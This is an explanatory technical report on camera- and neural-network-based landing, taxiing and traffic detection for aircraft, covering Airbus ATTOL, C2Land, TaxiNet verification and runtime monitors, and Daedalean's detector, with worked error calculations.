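Airbus started ATTOL to find out quickly whether an aircraft could navigate an airport by image recognition, without radio signals from the ground. *ATTOL Project Completion* (Airbus, 2020) gives the number of flights in the first and last stages, and Airbus (2020) describes the take-offs in between.

| Stage | Amount of testing | Use of the cameras |
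|---|---|---|
| Recording | About 450 flights | Collecting raw video to develop and tune the algorithms |
| Automatic take-off | 8 take-offs on 18 December 2019 | Guiding the aircraft along the runway |
| Automatic taxi, take-off and landing | 6 flights, each with 5 take-offs and landings | Guiding the aircraft on the ground and on the approach |

The total was over 500 flights, which leaves roughly 40 or more that Airbus does not explain. These may include the December take-offs, since eight take-offs do not fit the pattern of five per flight. Others may have been passive runs, the natural step before closed-loop flight, but Airbus does not mention any.

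About nine in ten flights only collected video. This is a little surprising, because engineers at Acubed's Wayfinder project wrote that they had few real landings and trained their network on simulator images. They may have written this before most of the video existed, or they may have used the video mainly for fine-tuning.

### What the crew and the cameras did

On the morning of 18 December 2019, two pilots and three engineers lined up the test aircraft on the runway at Toulouse-Blagnac airport. They engaged the autopilot while waiting for clearance, then moved the throttle levers to the take-off setting and monitored the aircraft. According to test pilot Yann Beaufils, it accelerated along the centreline and raised its nose at exactly the speed set in the system. A few seconds later it was airborne. The first take-off was at about 10:15, and the crew made all eight within four and a half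 hours.

In this sequence, only staying on the centreline needed a camera. Image recognition gave the autopilot the centreline's position, in place of the ILS. An airliner's ordinary instruments already measure its speed and the angle of its nose, which is enough to time and control the lift-off. Airbus does not explicitly describe this division between camera and instruments, but it fits the pilot's account.

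Take-off is therefore a mild first test of closed-loop vision, because a camera error can steer the aircraft sideways but not into the ground. At 140 knots, an aircraft pointing 1° off the centreline drifts sideways by about 1.3 metres per second. If its outer wheels start 16 metres from the runway's edge, the crew has about 13 seconds to notice and correct the drift, or less than three seconds if the error is 5°.

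Landing also requires the cameras to supply the vertical path. Wayfinder's network estimated the same two deviations that an autopilot takes from the ILS. The simplest design would feed those estimates to the autopilot in place of the radio signals and let the existing software control the engines and control surfaces. Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* confirms that image recognition developed at Acubed was used to land the A350, but does not describe how it was connected to the aircraft's other systems.

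It is also unclear how ATTOL's aircraft timed the flare. In an ILS landing, the autopilot times it using a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. If ATTOL's aircraft did the same, the network's height errors would have mattered much less in the last seconds before touchdown.

### What the announcements leave out

Neither announcement gives position errors, weather conditions, or the number of takeovers and abandoned attempts. The closest either comes to a measured result is Beaufils' remark that the aircraft "performed as expected". The only test airport they name is Toulouse-Blagnac.

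Airbus states that the six flights each included five take-offs and landings and tested autonomous capabilities, but it does not state that the system completed all thirty landings without the crew's help. Even thirty perfect landings would be too few to rule out rare errors.

The most useful missing figure would be the number of times pilots took over from the system. An alert pilot can land uneventfully after the neural network fails, so without that number, nobody outside the project can tell whether pilots had to intervene never or on every flight.

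A smooth landing doesn't show how accurate the vision system was. If the network places the centreline 3 metres too far to the left, the autopilot steers the aircraft 3 metres left of the true centreline and the measured deviation is zero. An independent record of the aircraft's position would reveal the error. Airbus surely kept one, but the announcements don't include it.

A network may perform better on runways in its training data, as Daedalean's did. If Airbus made most of its recordings and all thirty landings at Toulouse, the landings were an easier test of its network than landings at an unfamiliar airport would have been.

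In a later account of its research, Airbus lists bad weather, late alignment with the runway and airfields without landing equipment among the complications it took up after ATTOL. This suggests that the ATTOL flights largely avoided them.

Airbus called the result a world first, and FlightGlobal reported the claim in the company's own words. The claim applies only to commercial aircraft, since a light aircraft had landed automatically with the help of cameras a year earlier.

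### C2Land, where the camera checked the satellites

That aircraft was a twin-engined Diamond DA42 belonging to the Technical University of Munich. The university had worked since 2013 with the Technical University of Braunschweig on C2Land, a publicly funded German project to develop automatic landing for small aircraft. *Vision-augmented automatic landing of a general aviation fly-by-wire demonstrator* (Kügler, Mumm and colleagues, 2019) gave the lack of landing equipment at small airfields as a reason for the work.

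The Munich team added actuators that let a computer move the flight controls, and kept a full set of conventional controls for a safety pilot. According to AIN's *Automatic Landing Tested in DA42*, the aircraft first landed automatically on 30 November 2016, using satellite navigation with corrections from the ground. It first landed automatically with cameras on 21 May 2019 at Wiener Neustadt in Austria. The flight controls already worked when the team added the cameras, which made the tests easier to interpret.

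AIN reports that the safety pilot, Thomas Wimmer, had to lower the landing gear and flaps when the system signalled, and that the system did not operate the brakes. GPS World's *Aircraft lands autonomously without ground assistance* describes him as sitting through the procedure with folded hands, but he can't have done so from start to finish.

Accounts of the landing also differ on what the cameras did. TU Braunschweig's *Safe landings without navigation aids on the ground* (2019) explains that satellites provided the primary position and the cameras monitored it, though the same announcement quotes Wimmer as saying the system guided the aircraft "with optical navigation". Satellite positions are usually accurate enough for a landing, but it is hard to know when they are wrong, and without equipment on the ground, an autopilot may follow them only down to 200 feet. The cameras were meant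 to provide the missing check below that height, a part of the descent that lasts about 30 seconds on a 3° path at 75 knots.

This is the reverse of using GPS to cross-check a camera, as a Daedalean-style autonomous system might. A camera error in C2Land would mainly cause a false alarm or hide a satellite error, whereas in ATTOL it would steer the aircraft. The cameras still have to be accurate, because their errors limit what the comparison can detect. Suppose the satellite height has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the camera height one of 2 metres. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

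√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 metres

If the system raises an alarm at three standard deviations, it tolerates a disagreement of up to 6.7 metres. If the camera were as precise as satellite positioning, the limit would be 4.2 metres.

The separation may not have been complete. TU Braunschweig's project description, *Optisch unterstützte autonome Landung von eVTOLs und Flächenflugzeugen*, mentions software that combines measurements into a single position. If those measurements included positions derived from the camera, a camera error could also have shifted the flight path slightly.

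**Rules instead of a trained network.** C2Land's image processing was probably not learned. The project description sets out a sequence of conventional steps:

1. Convert the picture to shades of grey, with special care for infrared images so that little detail is lost.
2. Turn every pixel black or white, for example with the Otsu method, which picks the brightness cut-off that best separates light pixels from dark ones.
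3. Find the edges, where brightness changes sharply, and keep the straight lines.
4. Use fixed criteria to decide which lines are the sides, threshold and centreline of the runway.
5. Calculate the aircraft's position from the geometry of those lines.

If the runway briefly disappears, other software follows features from one frame to the next. The researchers found lines much more reliable than corners at long range. This finding supports Daedalean's choice of parameters over Airbus's corner-based designs.

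The same group has trained neural networks to detect runways, but it prefers methods that regulators could approve today. Although its description does not identify the software used on the 2019 flights, one of the project's papers from that year has "model-based" detection in its title, which suggests that the flights used the rules. Acubed had rejected such rules as too brittle. C2Land shows that they were good enough for at least one automatic landing with satellite guidance, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform with worn paint or snow.

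The C2Land researchers describe their preparations for the flights in more detail than Airbus does. They first flew approaches by hand in Braunschweig, in a Dornier Do 128-6, to record images for developing the software. They also tested the navigation system with real hardware in a simulation before installing it in the DA42.

On the earlier flights, the pilot had to fly the aircraft to the start of the landing path. *Extension of the Capabilities of an Automatic Landing System*, by Scherer, Mishra and Holzapfel, describes later software that flies this part too and can abandon a landing by itself. The team first ran the software entirely on computers, with a model of the aircraft, its sensors and the wind. The tests covered every normal procedure and also long random series of commands, which can expose combinations that nobody thought to try. The team then repeated the same test plan with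 the real cockpit display and controls, while a computer simulated the aircraft in real time. They began flight tests only after both stages.

During an automatic approach on one test flight, the operator requested a different approach, and the system rejected the request as intended. The operator then cancelled the landing, and the aircraft climbed away by itself. After a second cancelled approach, it completed an automatic landing.

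Scherer and colleagues also mention a way to estimate rare failures in simulation, called subset simulation. Instead of waiting for a very bad landing to occur by chance, the method moves towards it in steps:

P(very bad) = P(slightly bad) × P(worse | slightly bad) × … × P(very bad | almost as bad)

If each of six factors is one in ten, their product is one in a million, but each factor takes only hundreds or thousands of simulated landings to estimate. The result covers only the disturbances included in the simulation. Engineers can model gusts and sensor noise fairly well, but they have no comparable model of when a network will misread a runway.

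Scherer and colleagues report "several" successful landings but give no exact number, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate for this project either. They tested the guidance software, and the paper does not describe any test of the cameras' accuracy.

### DragonFly and the missing pilot

Airbus next turned from routine flights to emergencies with DragonFly, a project started in November 2020. Airbus (2023) announced that its research subsidiary, Airbus UpNext, was testing automatic diversion, automatic landing and taxi assistance on an A350-1000. In flights that simulated an incapacitated crew member, the system planned a new route, taking account of terrain, weather and restricted airspace, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre.

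An emergency system of this kind needs a different safety argument. No pilot may be able to check it, but it also replaces a much worse alternative. Suppose nobody on board can fly the aircraft once in 10 million flight hours, and the automatic landing then fails once in 100 attempts. The combined rate is

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

which is the target for a Catastrophic failure on an airliner. A landing system that fails once in 100 attempts would be unacceptable on routine flights. The calculation holds only if the system never takes control by mistake when the pilots are well, so the function that activates it would need much stronger evidence than the landing itself.

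It is not clear whether DragonFly's cameras guided the automatic landing. In its announcement, Airbus compares the system to a dragonfly recognising landmarks but does not say what guided the landing. It also describes the next generation of vision algorithms for landing and taxiing as a separate project that was just starting. The DragonFly flights therefore can't be counted with ATTOL's thirty landings as evidence for machine-learning vision.

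On the ground at Toulouse-Blagnac, the system gave the crew audio warnings of obstacles, helped control speed and showed the route to the runway on an airport map. These functions were more advisory than ATTOL's automatic taxiing.

Acubed, which contributed to the project, thought the vision software still needed far more data. It planned to collect tens of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and developed its recording equipment on a Beechcraft Baron, a light twin-engine plane that is much cheaper to fly than an A350. Its example of a rare case was an elephant on a runway, which it says has happened at an African airport. Additional ordinary flights would hardly help with such cases, which may never appear in the training data unless the people collecting it think of them first.

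### Optimate and the A350 flight

Airbus tested its next system on an electric truck as part of Optimate, which Airbus (2024) presented as a three-year project on automatic taxiing and assistance for pilots. The truck carried a copy of an A350 cockpit. Its cameras were one of several sources of information, alongside radar, satellite and inertial navigation, and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

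Airbus' *Meet Optimate, an extra pair of eyes and ears for pilots* (2024) explains that the team used a truck because it costs less, produces less carbon dioxide and leaves test pilots free for other work. Closed-loop errors are also safer in a truck, which can stop if it misreads a line. The team started at UpNext's own site and then moved to Toulouse-Blagnac, where the truck had its own call sign and drove among aircraft under the direction of the control tower. The truck's collision software treated it as 64.7 metres wide, the wingspan of an A350.

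According to FlightGlobal (2025), one finding was that GPS did not establish an aircraft's position on the ground reliably enough. An aircraft needs a consistently accurate position to judge its distance from other wingtips. The project's head, Jonathan Rigaud, said the team was considering quantum sensors as an alternative to GPS.

The last step was to be a "gate-to-gate" mission, in which an A350 would taxi out, fly and taxi back in automatically. It would include a simulated weather diversion. The system would alert the crew and suggest another airport, but the crew would decide whether to go there. Pilots were also meant to be able to overrule Optimate's other protective functions.

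The project fell behind its plan:

| Step | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with the truck | Thousands of hours | Over 150 hours after about a year |
| A350-1000 on the ground | Automated taxiing in late 2024 | Ground tests in real traffic in March 2025 |
| Gate-to-gate A350 flight | Early 2026, as of 2025 | Still to come in June 2026 |

Comoglio reported in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (October 2026) that the project had ended after 500 hours of testing on the tarmac. The A350 flight does not appear to have taken place by then. Comoglio applies the phrase "gate-to-gate" to ground operations, which suggests that the project ended without the flight. Airbus could have made the flight without announcing it, but that would be odd after advertising it for more than two years.

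### Where Airbus stood in 2026

In June 2026, Airbus exhibited a Vision Landing Application at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Six years after ATTOL, the company still described the technology as research and "far from commercial certification". This description is more cautious than the 2020 announcement of autonomous landing but does not contradict it. ATTOL was meant to show that vision-based landing was physically possible, and a handful of supervised flights can show that.

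The company now calls the camera an "additional and independent" source of position. This is close to the camera's role in C2Land and fits the Airbus design by Klushyn and colleagues, in which the camera is one of several sensors. In such a system, a camera error can do only limited harm as long as the other sources work and the filter weights each correctly. But in the same statement, the company also anticipates landings at remote airstrips without ground equipment and in places where satellite navigation is unavailable. Most of the sources that could reveal a camera error would be missing there, so evidence that the camera works well as an extra source would not be enough.

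Airbus adds that its engineers must understand exactly how the onboard hardware behaves and be able to inspect every line of code. For a neural network, inspecting the code is easier than it sounds but also less useful, because the behaviour that matters comes from the weights.

According to the June account, the gate-to-gate A350 mission is the last research step before Airbus decides on industrial development and certification. Airbus has not said whether the end of Optimate changes that plan.

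## Keeping an aircraft on the centreline while taxiing

Airbus tested automatic taxiing in ATTOL and Optimate but published almost no error figures for it. Researchers have published far more about TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the painted centreline of a runway or taxiway. Boeing built it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and let outside researchers look for its faults. Their error figures come from the X-Plane flight simulator.

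### From a picture to a steering angle

A landing system has to estimate six numbers, but a taxiing system needs only two to follow a line on the ground: the aircraft's sideways offset from the line, p, and its heading error, θ, the angle between its nose and the line. The scale problem of the landing systems also largely disappears, because the camera is always at the same height above the pavement. TaxiNet's camera is on the right wing and faces forward. The network has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), and outputs only p and θ, which conventional code uses to steer the aircraft.

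Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give a simple steering law for this task. With p in metres and the angles in degrees, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

and the aircraft then moves as follows in a time step Δt:

new p = p + v · Δt · sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ

Here v is the taxi speed, 5 metres per second, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. The second equation gives the change in heading in radians.

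Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres right of the line and its nose points 5° to the right. The law gives −1.48 − 2.2 = −3.68, so the nosewheel turns 3.7° to the left. After one second the heading error falls to 1.3°, but the offset grows to 2.44 metres because the nose was pointing away from the line. If the calculation continues in one-second steps, the offset peaks at 2.55 metres and falls below 1.5 metres after seven seconds.

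The steering law uses estimates rather than the aircraft's true position, so a constant error in the estimated offset shifts the aircraft by the same distance, as it would in an automatic landing. A constant heading error also shifts the aircraft, by 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 metres, per degree. An error of 2.5° therefore shifts it by about 1.5 metres, the maximum deviation Boeing allows for TaxiNet.

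### Shadows, early mornings and a runway crossing

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions in which TaxiNet fails. Boeing gave the Berkeley members of the team the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. Their software varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. Each simulated run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, it had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there.

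TaxiNet passed only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed cases with the true offset and heading instead of the network's estimates, the controller passed every time, so the network caused the failures, not the steering law.

The system did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed about 1,450 metres along the test runway, where another runway crosses it and the centreline and edge markings disappear. A typical run through the crossing ended up about 30 metres beyond the permitted offset.

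A third weakness, harder to explain, was that results on cloudless afternoons swung up and down from one half-hour to the next, even though the picture was bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the swings disappeared. A real test campaign can't switch off shadows, so it would have needed many more runs to separate this cause from the others. Tyre marks, a more obvious possible cause, had a negligible effect.

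The 55% figure is more useful for comparing versions of TaxiNet than for estimating how it would perform in service. A third of the runs had rain, and the aircraft could start up to 30° off course, which a pilot would rarely allow.

### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues trained new versions on simulated images, keeping the size of the training set the same.

| Training images | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
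|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Mix spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Mix with more images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The first two retrained versions performed about equally well at all times of day and under every type of cloud. Errors at the crossing were harder to fix. The version trained on more images of the crossing rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers kept the random mix and added 20% more images, all from the crossing, and the pass rate fell from 82% to 73%.

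These gains probably overstate how well retraining would work at another airport, because the training images and test runs came from the same simulated runway and the same range of conditions. Even so, the best version failed one run in seven. Fremont and colleagues consider that failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy.

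### Stress tests and proofs on a smaller network

Much of the later research uses a far smaller network that Stanford researchers trained for the same task. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, enough to show the painted lines but few enough for mathematical analysis.

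In 400 ordinary simulated runs, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never more than about 1 metre. This looks much better than TaxiNet's 55%, but these tests were easier. All the runs took place between 9 am and 3 pm, which excludes the early morning, and the aircraft started at most 5 metres from the centreline and at an angle of at most 20° to it.

Julian and colleagues then searched for small changes in pixel brightness that would steer the aircraft off the pavement. Changes of up to 2% of the brightness range never moved it more than 5 metres from the centreline. At 2.8%, they found a sequence of 26 pictures that steered it past the pavement edge, 10 metres from the centreline. Random changes of up to 3.5% did not, so a test with ordinary camera noise would have missed the problem.

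Such a carefully chosen sequence is unlikely to occur naturally, but the search also exposed a more ordinary weakness in the network, which was easiest to fool when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers moved the starting point so that the aircraft crossed over a dash, the same strategy no longer pushed it off course.

Katz and colleagues sought to prove how the system would behave on simulated pictures, rather than search for failures. They trained a second network to generate runway pictures from the offset, the heading error and two extra numbers, which represent variations such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining the two networks reduced the input from 128 pixels to four numbers. They then divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the most extreme steering commands possible in each,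 and traced which cells the aircraft could reach next.

If the aircraft starts with a small heading error, it provably stays on the runway from any offset and settles near the centre within 16 seconds. If it starts near the edge with its nose pointing outwards, the analysis cannot rule out that it leaves the runway.

The proof covers only images that the second network can generate. That network was trained on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work. The proof therefore probably doesn't cover the conditions in which Boeing's network failed.

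The task has since become a standard exercise for verification software. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the small network again, with the same 10-metre runway edges and a 16-second window. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark based on Katz and colleagues' combined network. Competing programs check whether the network's output stays close to a set of linear formulas. This work improves the tools for proving properties of networks, but it adds little evidence about real taxiways.

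### A monitor that can stop the aircraft

Another team in DARPA's programme tried to make the network's mistakes harmless without proving the network itself correct. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, worked with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota on a safeguard for Boeing's taxiing platform. The safeguard follows ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft that Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe in a paper on its second revision. Under the standard, simple software monitors a complex function and switches to a safe alternative when a limit is about to be crossed. The alternative can be a simpler controller, such as a line follower with fixed rules, but the Collins design uses the brakes.

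Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the offset without the neural network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's sideways velocity.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations when the other two are unavailable.

The software picks the estimate with the highest confidence, predicts where the aircraft would come to rest, and commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. In simplified form, the aircraft stays on the pavement if

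|p| + (v²/2a) · sin |θ| + u < distance from centreline to edge

where a is the braking deceleration and u is the uncertainty of the offset. Suppose the aircraft is heading 10° away from the line at 5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and knows its offset to within 1 metre. It needs 12.5 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. If the edge is 10 metres from the line, it has to brake before the offset reaches 6.8 metres. At half the speed, it can wait until 8.5 metres. Slowing down first therefore gives the network time to recover and avoids some unnecessary stops.

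A separate confidence monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. This design uses the result to decide when the network may resume after an intervention, so low confidence alone does not stop the aircraft.

The team tested the safeguard with networks that it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but does not give the number of runs or the offsets from the centreline.

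The team generated the safeguard's switching logic from a formal specification, together with a proof that the logic is correct. The aircraft should stop before the edge whatever the network outputs, as long as two conditions that the proof can't establish are met: the chosen offset estimate is within its stated error, and the brakes work as assumed.

The GPS and inertial position estimates drift because small errors accumulate. A sideways velocity error of 5 centimetres per second in the GPS signal becomes a position error of 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes 4.5 metres after 30 seconds. The design corrects this drift by resetting the GPS estimate from the computer-vision monitor and starting the inertial estimate from the better of the other two. This makes the monitors depend on one another, so if conventional vision mistakes an edge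 line for the centreline, the error can spread to all three. Glare or missing paint could also affect the neural network and the vision monitor together, since both need the camera.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to restrict steering commands to allow for errors in the network's position estimate. Its version of the network gives a set of positions, rather than just one, that should contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Software called a shield permits a command only if it is safe for every position in the set. If no command qualifies, the aircraft can stop or return control to the pilot.

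The 95% holds only if the images in use come from the same mix as those used to calibrate the set, and the aircraft's own steering changes that mix. There is also a limit to what such a shield can promise over many steps. Even if perception were perfect and the aircraft never ran out of permitted commands, the bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe position in n steps is

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

where λ is the risk the shield accepts at each step. With λ at one in 1,000, the bound is already 9.5% after 100 steps. In a mathematical model built from the network's error statistics, the new shield did reduce the risk compared with one that trusted a single estimate. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) continues this line of research.

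### Why taxiing is gentler than landing

An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, 1.5 metres off the centreline and pointing 5° away from it, takes about 20 seconds to reach a pavement edge 10 metres from the centreline, so a safety pilot has time to notice and brake. If the aircraft does run off the pavement, it will probably just put a wheel in the grass. A landing system that detects its own failure can abandon the approach, but it has no equivalent of HALT because the aircraft still has to land.

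However, the simulated speed of 5 metres per second, or about 10 knots, is at the low end of normal taxiing. EASA's guidance on machine learning, which includes a Boeing taxi system as an example, gives limits of 30 knots on straight sections and 10 knots in turns. At 30 knots, an aircraft braking at the same rate would need almost 120 metres to stop, instead of 12.5 metres.

### Crossing traffic and clearances

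Ground operations are slow, but they account for more than 10% of commercial aeroplane fatalities, according to Boeing (2025). One of the main dangers is a runway incursion, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. An aircraft can follow the centreline past the point where it should have stopped and into the path of another landing at 140 knots. Because its offset from the centreline is zero, it would still meet Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement, and the Collins monitors would not detect a problem. Stopping can also be dangerous, because the aircraft may block an active runway.

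Zhang, Poupart-Lafarge and colleagues (2020), in *A Software Architecture for Autonomous Taxiing of Aircraft*, call taxiing a "seemingly easier problem" than driving a car. In the Boeing example in EASA's guidance, however, taxiing involves much more than following a line. The system monitors the controller's radio instructions, picks out those meant for its aircraft and reads them back. It locates itself on a stored airport map, plans a route and shows it to the crew for approval, then steers, brakes and checks for obstacles. NASA names garbled radio messages and heavy workload among the causes of incursions, and software could also misinterpret an instruction.

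The aircraft stops at every holding point unless the controller has cleared it to continue, which limits the consequences of a missed instruction. The crew can override the system at any time, except that it reads instructions back to the controller without waiting for approval, so a wrong readback could go out before the pilots can correct it. The crew also has to check that the map is current and look up notices of temporary changes at the airport, because a sign or closed taxiway missing from the map could cause the route planner to choose a wrong route even if the camera follows every line correctly.

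### Tests on real aircraft in 2025 and 2026

Boeing tested automatic taxiing on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, at NASA's Ames centre in California in 2025. Engineers in a trailer typed the controllers' instructions and sent them to the aircraft, where the crew accepted them and either steered by hand or let the system taxi. The pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. The runway was quiet, and the team re-created normal airport activity digitally, so a mistake about traffic could not cause a collision.

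In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick describes the systems as based on machine learning and the tests as part of a joint project with EASA. Boeing's own account mentions "sensors and advanced systems" but does not specify whether a camera guided the steering. It also gives no offsets from the centreline or number of interventions, so the tests cannot be compared with the simulated results for TaxiNet. Boeing called the tests a stepping stone to a more realistic and complex airport.

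In September 2026, AirPro News' *NASA Tests Runway Safety and Flight Routing Tech With FAA* (2026) reported that NASA had finished testing autonomous runway sensors and digital routing software with Boeing, United Airlines and the FAA. The following month, Daleo's *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (2026) reported on another Caravan, modified by Reliable Robotics, at Albuquerque's international airport. The company says the aircraft taxied, took off and landed autonomously. This is evidence that automatic taxiing works on a real aircraft, but not necessarily that a camera can guide it.

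## Detecting other aircraft by camera

Landing and taxiing systems look for large, stationary objects that appear on a map. Another aircraft in flight is moving and unmapped, may be only a few pixels wide, and can appear anywhere in the picture. For long stretches there is no aircraft to find. Daedalean developed a detector for this task, and Avidyne adapted it for light aircraft as PilotEye, which the two companies have been trying to get certified. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* describes it as a system that backs up existing traffic equipment and scans for gliders, birds, parachutes and other hazards.

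### A small target that barely moves

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second report from EASA's joint work with Daedalean in 2020 and 2021, gives the most detailed public description of the detector. The images in its analysis are 4,290 pixels wide and have 12 million pixels in total. If the camera has a 60° field of view, the figure Aerospace Testing International gives for PilotEye's forward camera, a Cessna 172 at 2.5 nautical miles (NM) would be about 10 pixels from wingtip to wingtip, and its fuselage would be about one pixel wide.

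An aircraft on a collision course is harder to notice. Two aircraft flying straight at constant speed collide only if each stays in the same direction as seen from the other, so the other aircraft stays in one place in the image and slowly grows. At a closing speed of 240 knots, the Cessna's width increases by about 0.3 pixels in the first second, while a harmless aircraft crossing at 100 knots from the same distance would move about 45 pixels. Ten seconds before impact, the Cessna is still only half a degree wide, about the size of the full moon.

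Many older detectors subtract one frame from the next to find whatever has moved, so they are worst at finding aircraft on a collision course, which barely move in the image. In *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, James, Ford and Molloy (2019) trained a network to recognise aircraft by their appearance instead. To test it safely on a target without apparent motion, they filmed an aircraft from behind as it slowly pulled away, then played the two recordings backwards to simulate an approach. The system detected the aircraft in both, at an average distance of 1,972 metres.

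### From single images to a traffic display

Daedalean's detector processes an image in four steps:

1. Conventional software masks out any part of the camera's own aircraft, standardises the colours and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.
2. A neural network draws a box around each object it detects in a tile and gives it a category, such as fixed-wing aircraft, helicopter or drone, and a confidence value.
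3. A tracker, also conventional software, links the boxes from successive frames.
4. The aircraft's traffic system combines the tracks with traffic detected by radio and shows both to the pilot.

Each image needs at least 54 tiles to cover it. Three cameras at six frames per second would produce about 3.5 million tiles an hour, almost all without an aircraft. If the network wrongly found an aircraft in one tile in a million, it would still make three or four false detections an hour.

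The tracker removes many of these. Like the landing system's tracker, it allows for the camera's movement, waits for several matching detections before it confirms a target, and drops a target that the network stops detecting. The pilot sees only confirmed targets. When the network misses a confirmed target for a few frames, the tracker extrapolates the target's movement.

About once a second, the system outputs each target's category, relative position, size and time to collision, with their uncertainties. It marks each position as measured or extrapolated. The display uses different symbols for camera and transponder traffic, so the pilot knows where the information came from. It can also show an enlarged picture of the target. According to AIN (2025), PilotEye similarly merges its detections with ADS-B, the radio broadcasts in which aircraft report their GPS positions.

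The system is limited to use in visual conditions and daylight, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. It suppresses its output when the aircraft is less than 300 feet above the ground, because traffic on the ground could trigger alerts during take-off and landing. The cameras cover 220° horizontally and 66° vertically, so they cannot detect a faster aircraft approaching from behind.

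### Direction is easier than distance

The position of a box in the image gives the target's direction to a small fraction of a degree. Distance is harder to estimate because, as in landing, the calculation requires the target's size. A runway's width is in a database, but the software has to infer an unknown aircraft's size from its category or appearance. Daedalean's *Visual traffic detection* includes a glider with an 18-metre wingspan and a Cessna with an 11-metre one among its example targets. Software that misclassified the glider as the Cessna would place it at 61% of its true distance. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because the software would place a Cessna 2 NM away at 3.3 NM.

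The time to collision does not depend on knowing the size. If a is the area of the target's box at times t₁ and t₂, then

time to closest approach = (t₂ − t₁) / (√(a₂/a₁) − 1)

*AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula in a detector for small drones. The formula works because apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so the ratio of the widths shows how much of the distance the aircraft has covered. For the Cessna at 2.5 NM, the width grows from 9.7 to 11.2 pixels in five seconds, which gives the correct answer of 32.5 seconds. But a half-pixel error in the second width would change the answer to 24 or 49 seconds. The estimate becomes reliable only when the aircraft is closer, which leaves less time to act on it.

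### How missed frames become missed aircraft

A network that misses an aircraft in some frames may still give the tracker enough detections. Suppose it misses the aircraft in 30% of frames, and the tracker confirms a target after three detections among the six frames of one second. If the misses are independent, the tracker fails in about 7% of seconds. The chance that it fails for n seconds in a row is

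P(missed) = qⁿ

where q is the chance of failure in one second. For ten seconds this is about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is better than any aviation target requires.

The assumption of independence produces most of this result. Suppose instead that the network never detects 2% of aircraft, perhaps white gliders against white cloud, and misses the others in about 29% of frames. The average over all frames is still 30%, but the chance of missing an aircraft is now

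P(missed) = h + (1 − h) qⁿ ≈ 2%

where h is the share of aircraft that the network never detects. The per-frame figure is the same in both cases, but the missed-aircraft rate is billions of times higher in the second. More frames cannot reduce it below h.

Cima and colleagues describe isolated errors, which changing a single pixel might correct, and errors that persist from frame to frame. The public version of the report leaves out Daedalean's confidential analysis of how the tracker handles these errors.

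A strict tracker can also delay detection even when the network is fairly good. James and colleagues declared a detection only after the network had found the aircraft in 31 consecutive frames, about two seconds of video. If misses were independent, a network that missed one frame in 20 would take about five seconds on average to produce such a run, and one that missed one in ten would take about 17 seconds.

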